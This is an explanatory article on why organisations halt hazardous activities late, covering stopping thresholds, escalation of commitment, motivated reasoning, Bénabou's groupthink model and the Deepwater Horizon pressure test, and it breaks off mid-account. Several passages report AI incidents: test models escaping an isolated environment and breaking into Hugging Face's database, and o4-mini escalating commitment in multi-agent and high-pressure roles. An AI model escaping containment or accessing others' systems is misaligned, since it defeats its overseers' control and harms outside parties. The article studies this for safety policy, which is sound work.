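# How organisations come to halt risky activities: escalation, motivated reasoning and stop decisions

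## What a stop decision is and why its costs are uneven

A stop decision ends or suspends a hazardous activity rather than modifying it while it continues. Managers face one when engineers report a fault shortly before a launch, when an aircraft type already in service crashes, when patients on a new medicine fall ill, or when an AI model in training does something its developer never authorised. Psychologists, management scholars and accident investigators have tried to explain why organisations often make this decision late. Uneven costs explain part of the delay without any appeal to psychology. A stop costs money immediately and with certainty, while the harm it prevents might never have happened and would have fallen partly on outsiders. Even a calm, well-informed firm will therefore sometimes continue when everyone else would want it to stop.

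### Kinds of stop

A pause suspends an activity that the organisation expects to resume, usually after meeting some condition. In medicine, a clinical hold is a formal pause. *IND Application Procedures*, a US Food and Drug Administration guide to its rules for experimental drugs, defines a hold as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already under way. A restriction lets the activity continue within narrower limits. Like warnings, patches and further studies, it is a partial measure, a step short of stopping.

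Whether a step counts as a pause or a restriction depends on how one describes the activity. *Clinical Hold*, an entry in a US government medical glossary, distinguishes complete holds, which affect all the clinical work under an application, from partial holds, which affect some of it. Suppose a regulator halts the high-dose arm of a trial while the low-dose arm goes on. The trial has stopped for the high-dose patients but continues under a restriction for the sponsor. Likewise, a company that announces a pause may have paused only one programme out of twenty.

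A withdrawal takes a product off the market. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act distinguishes this from a recall. It defines withdrawal as preventing an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that organisations already have. A car maker that stops selling a model with faulty brakes has withdrawn it in this sense, but the cars already on the road stay dangerous until a recall reaches them. A permanent end goes further, because the firm gives up the activity for good and may dismantle whatever it would need to restart.

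O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out a similar range for AI models that a company offers over the internet. The milder measures leave the model running while the developer blocks particular users, caps the number of requests, filters outputs, removes features or forbids high-stakes uses. The "shutdown" measures include removing the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, imposing a moratorium until independent reviewers approve a return, and decommissioning the model, which includes destroying its data. They want developers to have the whole range ready, partly because a full shutdown can break products that customers have built on the model.

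### Where a stop can fall in AI development

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. It first trains a model on an enormous quantity of text and other data to give it general skills. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts tasks, often using tools such as a web browser, and learns from rewards for what it does. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and behaviour, lets its own staff use it for work, and finally releases it to customers. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a policy statement by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, groups these steps into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, a developer can halt one training run, all runs of a certain kind, or a test that has gone wrong. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the same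 statement by the Chinese news site IT之家, described a control that stops a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. During internal use, the developer can take the model away from staff or cut its access to the internet. It can also withhold a release, or restrict or withdraw a released model as long as it still controls access. Once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme because most of the restrictions become unenforceable.

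An AI model can harm outsiders well before its release. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. One model was unreleased, and the other was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such accidents to a new aeroplane crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

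Written policies already provide for stops at the earlier stages. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches its High capability threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features that recur across companies' policies. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*) commit to deciding whether to proceed with development, sale or use based on whether the risks are acceptable.

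### The stopping threshold

The simplest account of when to stop compares two sums of money. Let p be the probability that the activity causes harm if it continues, L the size of that harm, and C the cost of stopping. Assume that a stop removes the danger entirely. Continuing then carries an expected loss of p × L, and stopping carries a certain cost of C. Stopping is cheaper when

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

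The ratio C/L is the stopping threshold, the probability of harm above which stopping costs less than continuing.

Meteorologists use this rule to advise people who must decide whether to protect themselves against bad weather. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss an unprotected user would suffer, which the user should take whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1. American law has a similar rule, called the Hand rule after Judge Learned Hand, who applied it in 1947 to a barge that broke loose from its moorings. Under this rule, an owner is negligent if the burden of adequate precautions is smaller than the probability of the accident multiplied by the resulting injury.

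Suppose a firm would lose $50 million by stopping an activity that could cause $5 billion of harm. Stopping lowers the total expected loss if the probability of harm is above 50/5,000, or 1%. If the firm would bear only a tenth of the harm, $500 million, and other people the rest, its own threshold is 50/500, or 10%. In general, a firm's threshold is C/(s × L), where C is its cost of stopping, L is the total harm and s is the fraction of the harm it bears.

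| Probability of harm | Expected harm to everyone | Expected harm to the firm | Cost of stopping | Cheaper for society | Cheaper for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $25 million | $2.5 million | $50 million | Continue | Continue |
| 4% | $200 million | $20 million | $50 million | Stop | Continue |
| 12% | $600 million | $60 million | $50 million | Stop | Stop |

At any probability between 1% and 10%, the firm continues where society would stop, even though it has read the evidence correctly. The one-tenth fraction is hypothetical, but limited liability can produce it. A company worth $500 million can lose no more than that, however great the damage, because the law protects its owners' other wealth.

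Courts can narrow the gap by making a careless firm pay its victims, which raises s. How well the Hand rule does this is debatable. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test Hand used differs somewhat from the one modern economists attribute to him. They use game theory to examine whether his ruling would give people the right incentives to take precautions.

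Outsiders can also bear part of the cost of stopping, which narrows the gap by raising society's threshold. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down an AI model could, in some industries, lead to loss of life or serious economic damage among those who rely on it. If the invented firm's customers would lose $100 million from a stop, society's cost rises to $150 million and its threshold to 3%, while the firm's threshold stays at 10%. With customer losses of $450 million, the two thresholds would be equal. O'Brien and colleagues also expect this dependence to deepen as more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive tasks. If so, stopping may cost much more in the third year than in the first week.

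### The two errors

A firm can stop an activity that would have done no harm, or continue one that goes on to cause harm. Any sensible threshold for stopping produces many needless stops. Suppose the invented firm faces the same choice 100 times, each time with a 2% probability of harm. If it always stops, it spends $5 billion. If it always continues, it can expect two accidents costing $10 billion in total. Stopping every time costs half as much, but about 98 of the 100 stops would look like mistakes in hindsight because the activity would have done no harm.

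A needless stop is easy to see. The firm's accounts show a $50 million loss, the product is late, and everybody knows which manager gave the order. That manager has no accident to point to as justification. A colleague who continues at the same odds will meet the deadline 98 times out of 100, and superiors will probably credit good judgement. Where the harm is slow or hard to trace, as with a rare side effect of a medicine, everyone may escape blame even in the other two cases.

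Palmer and Richardson note that forecast users can check after a season of forecasts whether acting on them was worthwhile. A firm deciding whether to shut one reactor or halt one large training run has no comparable series of decisions to average over.

Needless stops can also do damage beyond C. Roulston and Smith (2004) altered the meteorologists' model so that fewer people heed warnings as the rate of false alarms rises. In their version, a forecaster can do better by warning only when the probability is some way above C/L. The argument also applies to an engineer whose objections managers have learned to ignore. It applies less well to a manager who can order the stop, because the order works whether or not anyone believes the danger is real.

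One remedy is to limit the harm that needless stops do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes such a rule, which OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face break-in. When monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the affected activity. The threshold for a short pause in one workload can be very low because the pause does little harm compared with a successful attack on another company.

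### Costs now, harm later and elsewhere

OpenAI's larger pause of August 2026 cost more. For two weeks, the company suspended RL training on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its safeguards. Help Net Security reported that the new security standards had caused "significant costs and delays" to OpenAI's research, and that the expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covered. *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relayed investors' accounts that OpenAI's operating loss at the time had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter, on revenue of $6.7 billion, and that slow growth had disappointed some shareholders.

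Nobody could put comparable figures on the harm the pause might prevent, and much of that harm would have fallen outside the company. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Uneven costs make a stop less likely but do not rule it out, as OpenAI's pause shows.

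The case for stopping is weaker still when the harm is delayed. If the invented firm's $5 billion of harm would arrive in ten years, and the firm discounts future money at 10% a year, the harm is worth about $1.9 billion today. The threshold rises from 1% to 2.6%, or to 26% for a firm that bears only a tenth of the harm. Managers who expect to have changed jobs by then may set their own threshold even higher, and so may a firm that expects its rivals to carry on.

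### Uncertainty and the value of waiting

The simple model assumes that p is known, but engineers often disagree about it, sometimes by a factor of a hundred. Suppose one engineer puts the probability of harm at 0.1% and another, equally well qualified, puts it at 10%. If the manager gives both estimates equal weight, the probability is about 5%, five times society's threshold in the example. A manager who uses only the estimate that seems more plausible may settle on 0.1% and continue, ignoring a high estimate that matters even if it is probably wrong.

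The model also offers only two choices, but a firm can often find out more before it commits itself. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) analysed this third option for doctors treating a patient who may or may not have a disease. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease instead of one. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further tests above the upper one, and runs the test and acts on the result in between. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment.

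The same reasoning fits the invented firm. Let p now be the probability that a suspected danger is real, and assume that a real danger will certainly cause the $5 billion of harm unless the firm stops. The firm can pause briefly and run a test, at a total cost of $5 million. The test detects a real danger 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none. After an alarm the firm stops for good, and otherwise it resumes. In millions of dollars, the expected cost of this course is

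5 + p × (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 5,000) + (1 − p) × (0.1 × 50) = 10 + 1,035p.

Continuing without a test costs 5,000p, and stopping outright costs 50. Testing is therefore cheapest when p is between about 0.25% and 3.9%. Above 3.9% the firm should stop without waiting for the result, because the test misses one real danger in five and each miss costs $5 billion. For a firm that bears a tenth of the harm, testing is cheapest between 2.7% and about 30%. Such a firm will still commission studies at probabilities several times higher than the point where stopping outright becomes best for society.

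These figures assume that the activity halts during the test. If it continues, the harm may occur before the result arrives, and testing loses some of its advantage. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI took the safer course in August 2026, keeping its largest planned RL run on hold while smaller runs and evaluations supplied evidence about the model's behaviour. A test is also worth running only if one of its possible results would change the decision. If the probability is still below the lower threshold after the first bad news, it is rational to carry on.

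## Why commitment grows after bad news

People sometimes put more money or effort into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Psychologists and management scholars call this escalation of commitment. A firm can have sound reasons to carry on after a warning, such as a low probability of harm or a test that is still running, but escalation is harder to defend.

Suppose a manager persuades her board to spend $30 million on a new battery design, and a year later the batteries fail their tests. If she recommends dropping the design, she admits her original judgement was poor. If she asks for another $10 million to fix it, she can still say the design was sound and needed more time. If the repair also fails, she will have to account for $40 million instead of $30 million, which gives her a stronger reason to ask again.

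### Staw's experiment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the management scholar Barry Staw tested whether responsibility for a choice makes people invest more in it when it turns out badly. He had 240 business students play an executive at a company with falling income. The company had $10 million to spend on research and development in one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves, while others learned that a different executive had already chosen. The students then saw five years of further results, in which either the chosen division had recovered and the other had declined, or the reverse. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions in any proportion.

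The experiment had four conditions, because each student either was or was not responsible for the first choice, and that choice had gone either well or badly. To make the responsibility feel real, Staw had the students who chose for themselves write a short justification and put their names on the pages of the case materials. Students gave far more to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves than when somebody else had.

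Giving money to a failing division can be reasonable, because a division in trouble may be the one that most needs research. The comparison between the two groups suggests a bias. Both saw a failing division and had the same sum to divide, so the difference in what they gave it must come from one group having made the first choice.

### Other explanations

Staw explained escalation as self-justification, in which people invest again to show themselves or others that they were right the first time. He later gave more weight to the hope of recovery. In *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (1981), he pointed out that people can often recoup their losses after a setback by committing still more to the same course, which can start a cycle. Suppose a manager can stop now and lose $10 million for certain, or spend $4 million more for a 20% chance of recovering all $14 million. Continuing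 is worse on average, with an expected loss of $11.2 million. According to prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose under risk, many people will still take the gamble because it offers the only way to avoid a loss.

Money already spent can also seem like a reason to continue, because stopping would waste it. Economists call such spending a sunk cost and advise ignoring it, since neither continuing nor stopping will bring it back. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 laboratory experiments and found that sunk costs had a large effect on participants' willingness to continue imaginary projects, especially those involving information technology.

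People may also persist because a project seems nearly finished, or because they fear that changing course will make them look unreliable. Some feel an urge to act after bad news, and putting in more money can seem more like action than letting the project lapse.

These explanations give different predictions about what happens when a new manager takes over, which matters to any firm that hopes to stop escalation by replacing the person in charge.

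| Explanation | Why more money follows bad news | Should a newcomer persist too? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | The manager wants the first choice to look right | No, because someone else made it |
| Recouping losses | More spending offers the only chance to break even | Only if the newcomer inherits the loss |
| Sunk cost | Stopping would waste what the firm has spent | Yes |
| Nearness to completion | Little seems left to do | Yes |
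| Reputation | A reversal looks weak | Less, unless the newcomer has endorsed the project |

Some evidence suggests that newcomers inherit commitments. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) cites research in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation but that neither was necessary for it, so self-justification cannot be the whole explanation.

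By 2012, researchers had been proposing explanations for escalation for more than 35 years. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues observed in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012) that hardly anyone had compared these explanations systematically. They used a meta-analysis, a statistical method of pooling studies, to compare the many supposed causes of escalation and the power of the theories behind them.

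### Repeating the experiment

Later attempts to reproduce Staw's result have had mixed success. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, reran the condition in which people are responsible for a choice that has gone badly, and found no escalation. Participants who tended to dwell on threatening information cut the failing division's funds, as did those who believed that outside forces control events. People with the opposite traits ignored the bad results and split the money about equally. Because the Singers used only this condition, they could not tell whether people who had not made the first choice would have given less.

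Białek and his co-authors ran all four conditions with 365 Polish speakers, about one and a half times as many participants as Staw had. They expected people who were good with numbers, or inclined to check their first intuitions, to escalate less, but they found no escalation. Participants gave more money to successful divisions than to failing ones, and who had made the first choice made no measurable difference. Boredom does not seem to explain this, since only 40 participants took the easy option of splitting the money equally.

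Białek and colleagues left out the written justification, on the grounds that writing about a choice also makes people remember it better, which would muddle the result. This change may matter, because if people escalate to defend their own decisions, putting their reasons on record could be part of the cause. Managers in real firms nearly always record their reasons, in business cases, board papers and safety submissions. The Polish result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that responsibility alone is enough to cause escalation than against the claim that people escalate after publicly defending a choice.

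*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support for Staw's finding. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. FORRT's online record of replications, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists a failed attempt by Białek's team and a 2022 study with mixed results, which tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. Białek and colleagues mention earlier work that found the effect in simulated management decisions but not in marketing, and among German participants but not Chinese ones.

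The evidence on sunk costs has a similar weakness. In one experiment that Białek and colleagues describe, the same participants honoured sunk costs in hypothetical stories but did the reverse in an actual task. The large effect in the meta-analysis may therefore overstate how much sunk costs influence people who have something to lose. Escalation probably occurs in some settings, but Staw's experiment does not establish it as a general law of management.

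### Language models given the same task

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave versions of Staw's task to a large language model, which might have learned human decision-making habits from its training text. They ran 6,500 trials in four studies, all with OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model from April 2025.

The first study followed Staw's design, with 500 trials in each condition. In place of a signature, the researchers told the model that its continued employment depended on sound judgement. The model divided the $20 million as follows.

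| Who made the first choice | How the chosen division had done | Average amount it then received |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Badly | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | Badly | $5.18 million |
| The model | Well | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | Well | $14.19 million |

The model moved money away from failing divisions, and moved slightly more when it had made the original choice. Staw's students had shown the opposite pattern.

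In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. When the vice-president wanted to put more into a failing division, the model did not support the plan in any of 500 trials. The paper also reports an overall 26% rate of support for escalation, but this includes cases where the model endorsed a move to the other division, so it is a poor measure of escalation.

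Results changed when two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about the decision, after the researchers told them that their earlier investment had gone badly. The pairs escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy had the final say and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they were equals who had to decide jointly. Agreement between equals may have strengthened the original choice instead of exposing it to criticism. However, the figures need checking because the paper's averages are inconsistent. It reports that the average share going to consumer products was 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, but 0.487 for both together. The groups were almost equal in size, so the combined average should be about 0.73.

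In the last study, the model played a finance executive under heavy pressure who had championed one division for more than twenty years while it declined and a rival division gained. The executive's stock options depended on the failing division, and he or she also faced damage to reputation, possible dismissal, a divorce and a child's college fees. Across 2,000 trials, the model gave the failing division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in nearly every trial.

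Barkett and colleagues compared this result with an even split rather than with a control in which the executive had no personal stake, so it is unclear which pressure mattered or how much. The stock options also gave the executive a selfish reason to fund the division, even with a clear view of its prospects. The model may therefore have been portraying a conflict of interest rather than a failure of reasoning. Barkett and colleagues accept that the scenario is extreme and that other models may behave differently.

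Even so, the study gives a reason not to judge a decision-maker, human or artificial, only by how it handles isolated investment choices on its own. A company might test a model this way, find no bias, and then place it in a group of agents with long-standing roles and shared plans. Barkett and colleagues warn that detailed professional identities and consultation among several models could create the conditions for escalation.

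### Shoreham

Most experiments on escalation last less than an hour and involve one person. In *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, Ross and Staw (1993) studied how it works in an organisation over many years, using the Long Island Lighting Company's decision to build the Shoreham nuclear power plant in New York State. When the company announced the project in 1966, it expected to spend $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion, about 67 times the estimate, while American consumer prices rose roughly fourfold. The company abandoned the plant under an agreement with the state before it began operating.

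Management scholars commonly sort the factors behind escalation into four groups. Project factors are economic, such as a large payoff that arrives only at the end. Psychological factors include self-justification and the hope of recovering losses. Social factors involve other people, such as colleagues who expect consistency or critics to whom a manager does not want to concede. Structural factors arise from the organisation and its surroundings, such as when jobs, contracts, loans and political alliances come to depend on the project.

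Ross and Staw found support at Shoreham for a temporal model, in which the forces that keep a project going change in relative strength over time. A project usually starts because it promises a good return. When early results disappoint, the managers who backed it have to defend their judgement, and as the dispute becomes public they have to do so in front of others. By the time the economic case has collapsed, the organisation may have arranged so much of its business around the project that stopping would threaten the organisation's survival. Even a manager who joins at that stage, with no personal attachment to the original plan, may find it almost impossible to stop.

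Each loan or supply contract tied to a project adds to the cost of abandoning it, so it may take worse news to make the organisation stop. A negotiated exit can lower that cost by sharing the loss among several parties.

Nuclear power is a hazardous industry, but the escalation at Shoreham was financial. The plant never went into service, so the case shows how a company can keep paying for a project, but not how it responds when a running reactor shows signs of danger.

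### When persistence is reasonable

Some scholars argue that a long, expensive failure can result from a series of sensible decisions, not only from biased judgement. Suppose a firm expects to spend $100 million building a plant that will be worth $120 million. After it has spent the $100 million, engineers report that the work needs another $80 million. The firm should continue, because spending $80 million more will bring it a plant worth $120 million. If there is then a second overrun of $80 million, the same reasoning applies. By the time the plant is finished, the firm will have spent $260 million on it, although at each stage the plant's value exceeded the expected cost of finishing it.

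*The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) reached a similar conclusion by simulation. Its general model of how organisations recommit resources to a project produced what looked like escalation without any decision error. Total spending is therefore poor evidence of bias. An investigator has to ask what managers could have known each time they approved more money.

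The defence has limits even when only money is at stake. In the example, the firm accepted a third estimate from engineers whose first two had been badly wrong. A careful manager would have adjusted the third to account for those errors, and might well have found that the remaining cost exceeded $120 million. Persistence becomes unreasonable when people keep treating each overrun as a one-off.

Uncertainty gives a stronger argument for carrying on. Suppose a project needs $50 million to finish and has a 20% chance of being worth $200 million, with no value otherwise. A firm that had to decide today should give up, because the expected return is 0.2 × 200 − 50, a loss of $10 million. If a trial lasting a year and costing $4 million would reveal which case holds, the firm could run the trial and finish only after a good result. In millions of dollars, that plan has an expected value of

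0.2 × (200 − 50) − 4 = 26.

The benefit of keeping a choice open, which economists call option value, can justify spending on a project even when the best current estimate is that it will lose money.

The calculation depends on the firm abandoning the project after a bad result. If its managers would find a reason to finish anyway, the expected value is 0.2 × 200 − 50 − 4, a loss of $14 million, and the firm would have done better to stop at once. A manager who asks for one more year to learn the facts should therefore be able to state which findings would end the project. Otherwise, the manager may be using option value to justify escalation.

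When a project is hazardous, waiting to decide whether to stop it can itself cause harm. Suppose the trial year carries a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $50 million, which turns the gain of $26 million into a loss of $24 million. A firm that would bear only a tenth of the harm counts just $5 million of expected harm, so it still sees a gain of $21 million and will prefer to wait.

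The possibility of irreversible harm also changes which choice keeps options open. A firm that pauses can usually restart, at some cost, once it has learned more, but nobody can reverse a death or recall a contaminant that has spread through a water supply. Keeping options open can be a reason for patience with a doubtful investment, but here it is a reason to pause early. That reason is weaker if the pause would itself be hard to undo, as when a specialist team would disperse, or if the firm can learn about the danger only by operating. For example, rare side effects of a medicine may appear only after many people have taken it. The patients then bear the risk of gathering the evidence, and its value to the firm does not by itself justify exposing them to that risk.

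### From failing investments to dangerous ones

Most of this research concerns projects that lose money, and none of the investment experiments described here asked participants to put anyone's safety at risk. A hazardous activity may be highly profitable, and the bad news may be that it endangers people who have no share in the profits. When a company keeps selling a dangerous but profitable product, greed or the fact that the harm falls mainly on other people may be enough to explain it.

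Barkett and colleagues illustrate escalation with two friends who have bought tickets to a distant basketball game. A severe snowstorm hits on the day of the game, and the more they paid for the tickets, the more willing they are to drive through it. The storm makes the trip more dangerous but doesn't change how good the game is. Money already spent may similarly make a firm more willing to accept a risk it would have refused at the outset. Białek and colleagues cite a medical example in which doctors continue an unsuccessful treatment that they would not begin for another patient with identical symptoms. A manager can check for this in a hazardous activity by asking whether the firm would start it today, knowing what it now knows.

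Self-justification may even be stronger where lives are at stake, because an executive who approved an unsafe product has to admit to exposing people to harm, not just to wasting money. The hope of recouping losses applies less directly, because a profitable activity has no losses to recover. But managers who already count next year's profits as theirs may see stopping as a certain loss and an accident as a loss they have a good chance of avoiding. They would then face the same kind of gamble as the manager who spends $4 million more in the hope of breaking even.

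A failing project uses up the firm's funds until a lender or the board refuses to supply more, whereas a profitable hazardous activity funds itself. Bad news about the hazardous activity also often arrives as complaints, odd test results or near misses, which are easier to dispute than a loss in the accounts.

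## How evidence of danger is reasoned away

To dispute an odd test result or a run of complaints, people need an argument that they themselves find convincing. Psychologists call the biased search for such an argument motivated reasoning. People judge evidence more strictly when it contradicts the conclusion they want and more loosely when it supports it. This differs from lying because they end up believing the conclusion. It also differs from a firm knowingly continuing a dangerous activity because most of the harm would fall on others. Liability may deter such a firm, but it does little to deter managers who believe that nothing will go wrong.

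### The need for a justification

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed several decades of experiments. She concluded that people who want to believe something search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and believe it only if the resulting case seems good enough to persuade a neutral observer. They do not notice that the search is biased, because each fact it turns up may be true. An engineer who wants a launch to go ahead might remember three earlier alarms that proved false and forget two that proved real.

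In one of Kunda's own experiments, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risks as serious. Men showed no such difference. In a later experiment, heavy and light caffeine users read a detailed account of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. Participants whose habits put them at risk, as the study suggested, listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated the methods as less sound than other participants did. They could still tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones, but they rated all of them lower.

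The main objection to this research is that prior beliefs could produce the same results without any wishful thinking. If a pump has run safely for twenty years, its operator has good reason to doubt a single reading that suggests it is about to burst. Heavy coffee drinkers may likewise have thought coffee harmless before they read the article. Kunda accepted that most of the studies could be explained this way. She relied on the few that tried to rule it out, such as the caffeine experiment, in which men presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine as women but had nothing to fear from the article. Accident investigators can rarely make such a comparison. Managers of a hazardous activity usually have both a stake in continuing and a record of past success, so it is hard to tell which led them to discount a warning.

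Kunda also found that people reason more carefully when they expect to defend their judgements to others. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, telling participants that they would have to do so reduced bias if they were told before they saw the evidence, but had no effect if they were told afterwards. A firm that convenes a review panel after its engineers have interpreted the data may therefore reduce those engineers' bias less than it hopes. Careful reading does not fully prevent bias either, since the caffeine users read the study closely and were still biased.

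### When people stop looking

Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how much evidence people demand before they accept an unwelcome conclusion. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes one of their experiments, in which participants believed they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it changed colour. The researchers told some participants that a change would mean they were healthy, and others that it would mean they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed, so the same result was bad news for the first group and good news for the second.

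Participants who hoped for a change took longer to decide that the test was over and were more likely to test themselves again. They also thought of more unusual things in their recent lives that might have affected the result, and rated the test as less accurate. The pair's first experiment had a similar outcome. According to Decision Science News, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. They stopped after a few unflattering cards when they disliked him, but kept looking for something good when they liked him.

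Repeating only the tests that indicate danger makes a real danger more likely to be missed. Suppose a safety test detects a real danger 80% of the time, and errors in repeated runs are independent. A manager who accepts the first result will miss a real danger 20% of the time. A manager who repeats every failed test, up to three runs in all, and accepts the first pass will miss it about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). This can happen without anyone falsifying a result, and each repetition may have a respectable reason, since asking for a second test is often sensible and doctors do it routinely.

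### How denial spreads through a group

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou used a mathematical model to show when people in an organisation lead a realist to share their mistaken beliefs instead of letting the realist correct them. He wanted to explain the collective blindness that official inquiries had described at Enron, at investment banks, and at NASA before it lost the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia.

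Each member of a group decides whether to keep working on a joint project. Working costs the member c. The project later gives each member a payoff of

θ × [α × e + (1 − α) × E],

where e is 1 if the member works and 0 otherwise, and E is the average of everyone else's choices. The number α measures how much a member's fate depends on his or her own decision rather than on what colleagues do. The value of θ is positive if the project is sound (θ_H) and lower, possibly negative, if it is flawed (θ_L).

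In the model, the whole group sees a signal that the project is sound or flawed before anyone chooses. Each member can accept a bad signal or push it out of mind. While waiting for the outcome, members also feel hope or dread, represented as s times the payoff they expect. Denial therefore makes the wait somewhat more pleasant but leads to a worse decision.

The appeal of denial depends on what colleagues do. If θ_L is negative, every colleague who carries on with a flawed project makes the future worse for everyone else. A member who faces the facts must dread the damage those colleagues are causing, so their denial gives the member more reason to deny the problem too. If θ_L is positive, colleagues' misplaced enthusiasm does some good, which makes the bad news easier to accept. An overly cheerful sales team may fit the positive case, but a group running a dangerous plant does not.

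In a simple example, five engineers each put a weight of 0.2 on their own choice and 0.8 on the average choice of the other four. A sound project is worth 10 and a flawed one −10, working reduces an engineer's payoff by 1, and anticipation has a weight of 0.25. The example assumes that denial itself carries no penalty and that nobody discounts the future. Everyone thought the project was 80% likely to be sound before the signal showed that it was flawed.

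| What the other four do | Payoff from facing the facts | Payoff from denial | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| They accept the signal and stop | 0 | −0.5 | Facing the facts |
| They deny the signal and carry on | −10 | −9.5 | Denial |

If the others stop, an engineer who also stops loses nothing. One who carries on loses 1 in effort and 2 later, which outweighs the 2.5 gained from pleasant anticipation. If the others carry on, an engineer who faces the facts loses 10 in total, 8 because of the others and 2 in dread. One who joins in the denial loses 1 in effort and 10 later but gains 1.5 from hope in the meantime, for a total loss of 9.5. The hope is smaller here because habitual deniers in Bénabou's model know they tend to suppress bad news, so they remain only 80% confident.

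Both patterns can therefore sustain themselves in the same group with the same evidence, although denial leaves everyone far worse off. Bénabou showed that this can happen when

(1 − q) × (θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α) × (−θ_L),

where q is the initial probability that the project is sound. In the example the left side is 4 and the right side is 8. The weight on anticipation must also be moderate, between about 0.21 and 0.30 here. Below that range the engineers always face the facts, and above it they always deny them. Denial becomes more likely as members' fates become more closely tied together. In a hierarchy it tends to spread downwards, because a leader's decisions affect subordinates more than theirs affect the leader.

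Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. He relied on case studies and some suggestive data from the 2008 financial crisis. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely than comparable outsiders to buy a house at the peak of the market, and slower to sell as prices fell. This suggests that they did not know the boom was about to end.

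The model also leaves out the possibility that a lone realist could stop the others, which matters a great deal in hazardous work. If any member could halt the whole project, facing the facts would save that member from most of the loss, and denial would be much less appealing.

### The pressure test on Deepwater Horizon

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 men and starting the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The oil company BP was in charge of the well, called Macondo, and the contractor Transocean owned the rig and employed its drilling crew. The men interpreting the evidence that evening were directly above the well, so it is hard to explain what the crew did by supposing that they had less to lose from an accident than from stopping.

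The Deepwater Horizon crew had finished drilling and was preparing to leave the well for another rig to complete. Cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out, and only a negative pressure test could check it. In this test the crew lowers the pressure inside the well, and if the cement holds, the pressure stays at zero and no fluid flows out. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) reconstructed the test from pressure records, witness testimony and notes of BP's interviews.

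Just before 5 p.m. the crew tried to release the pressure in the drill pipe, which ran from the rig down into the well. They could not get it below 260 pounds per square inch (psi), and when they closed the pipe the pressure climbed to 1,262 psi. At about 5.10 p.m. they noticed the fluid level dropping in the riser, the wide pipe connecting the rig to the wellhead on the seabed. A rubber seal around the drill pipe was leaking, so they tightened it.

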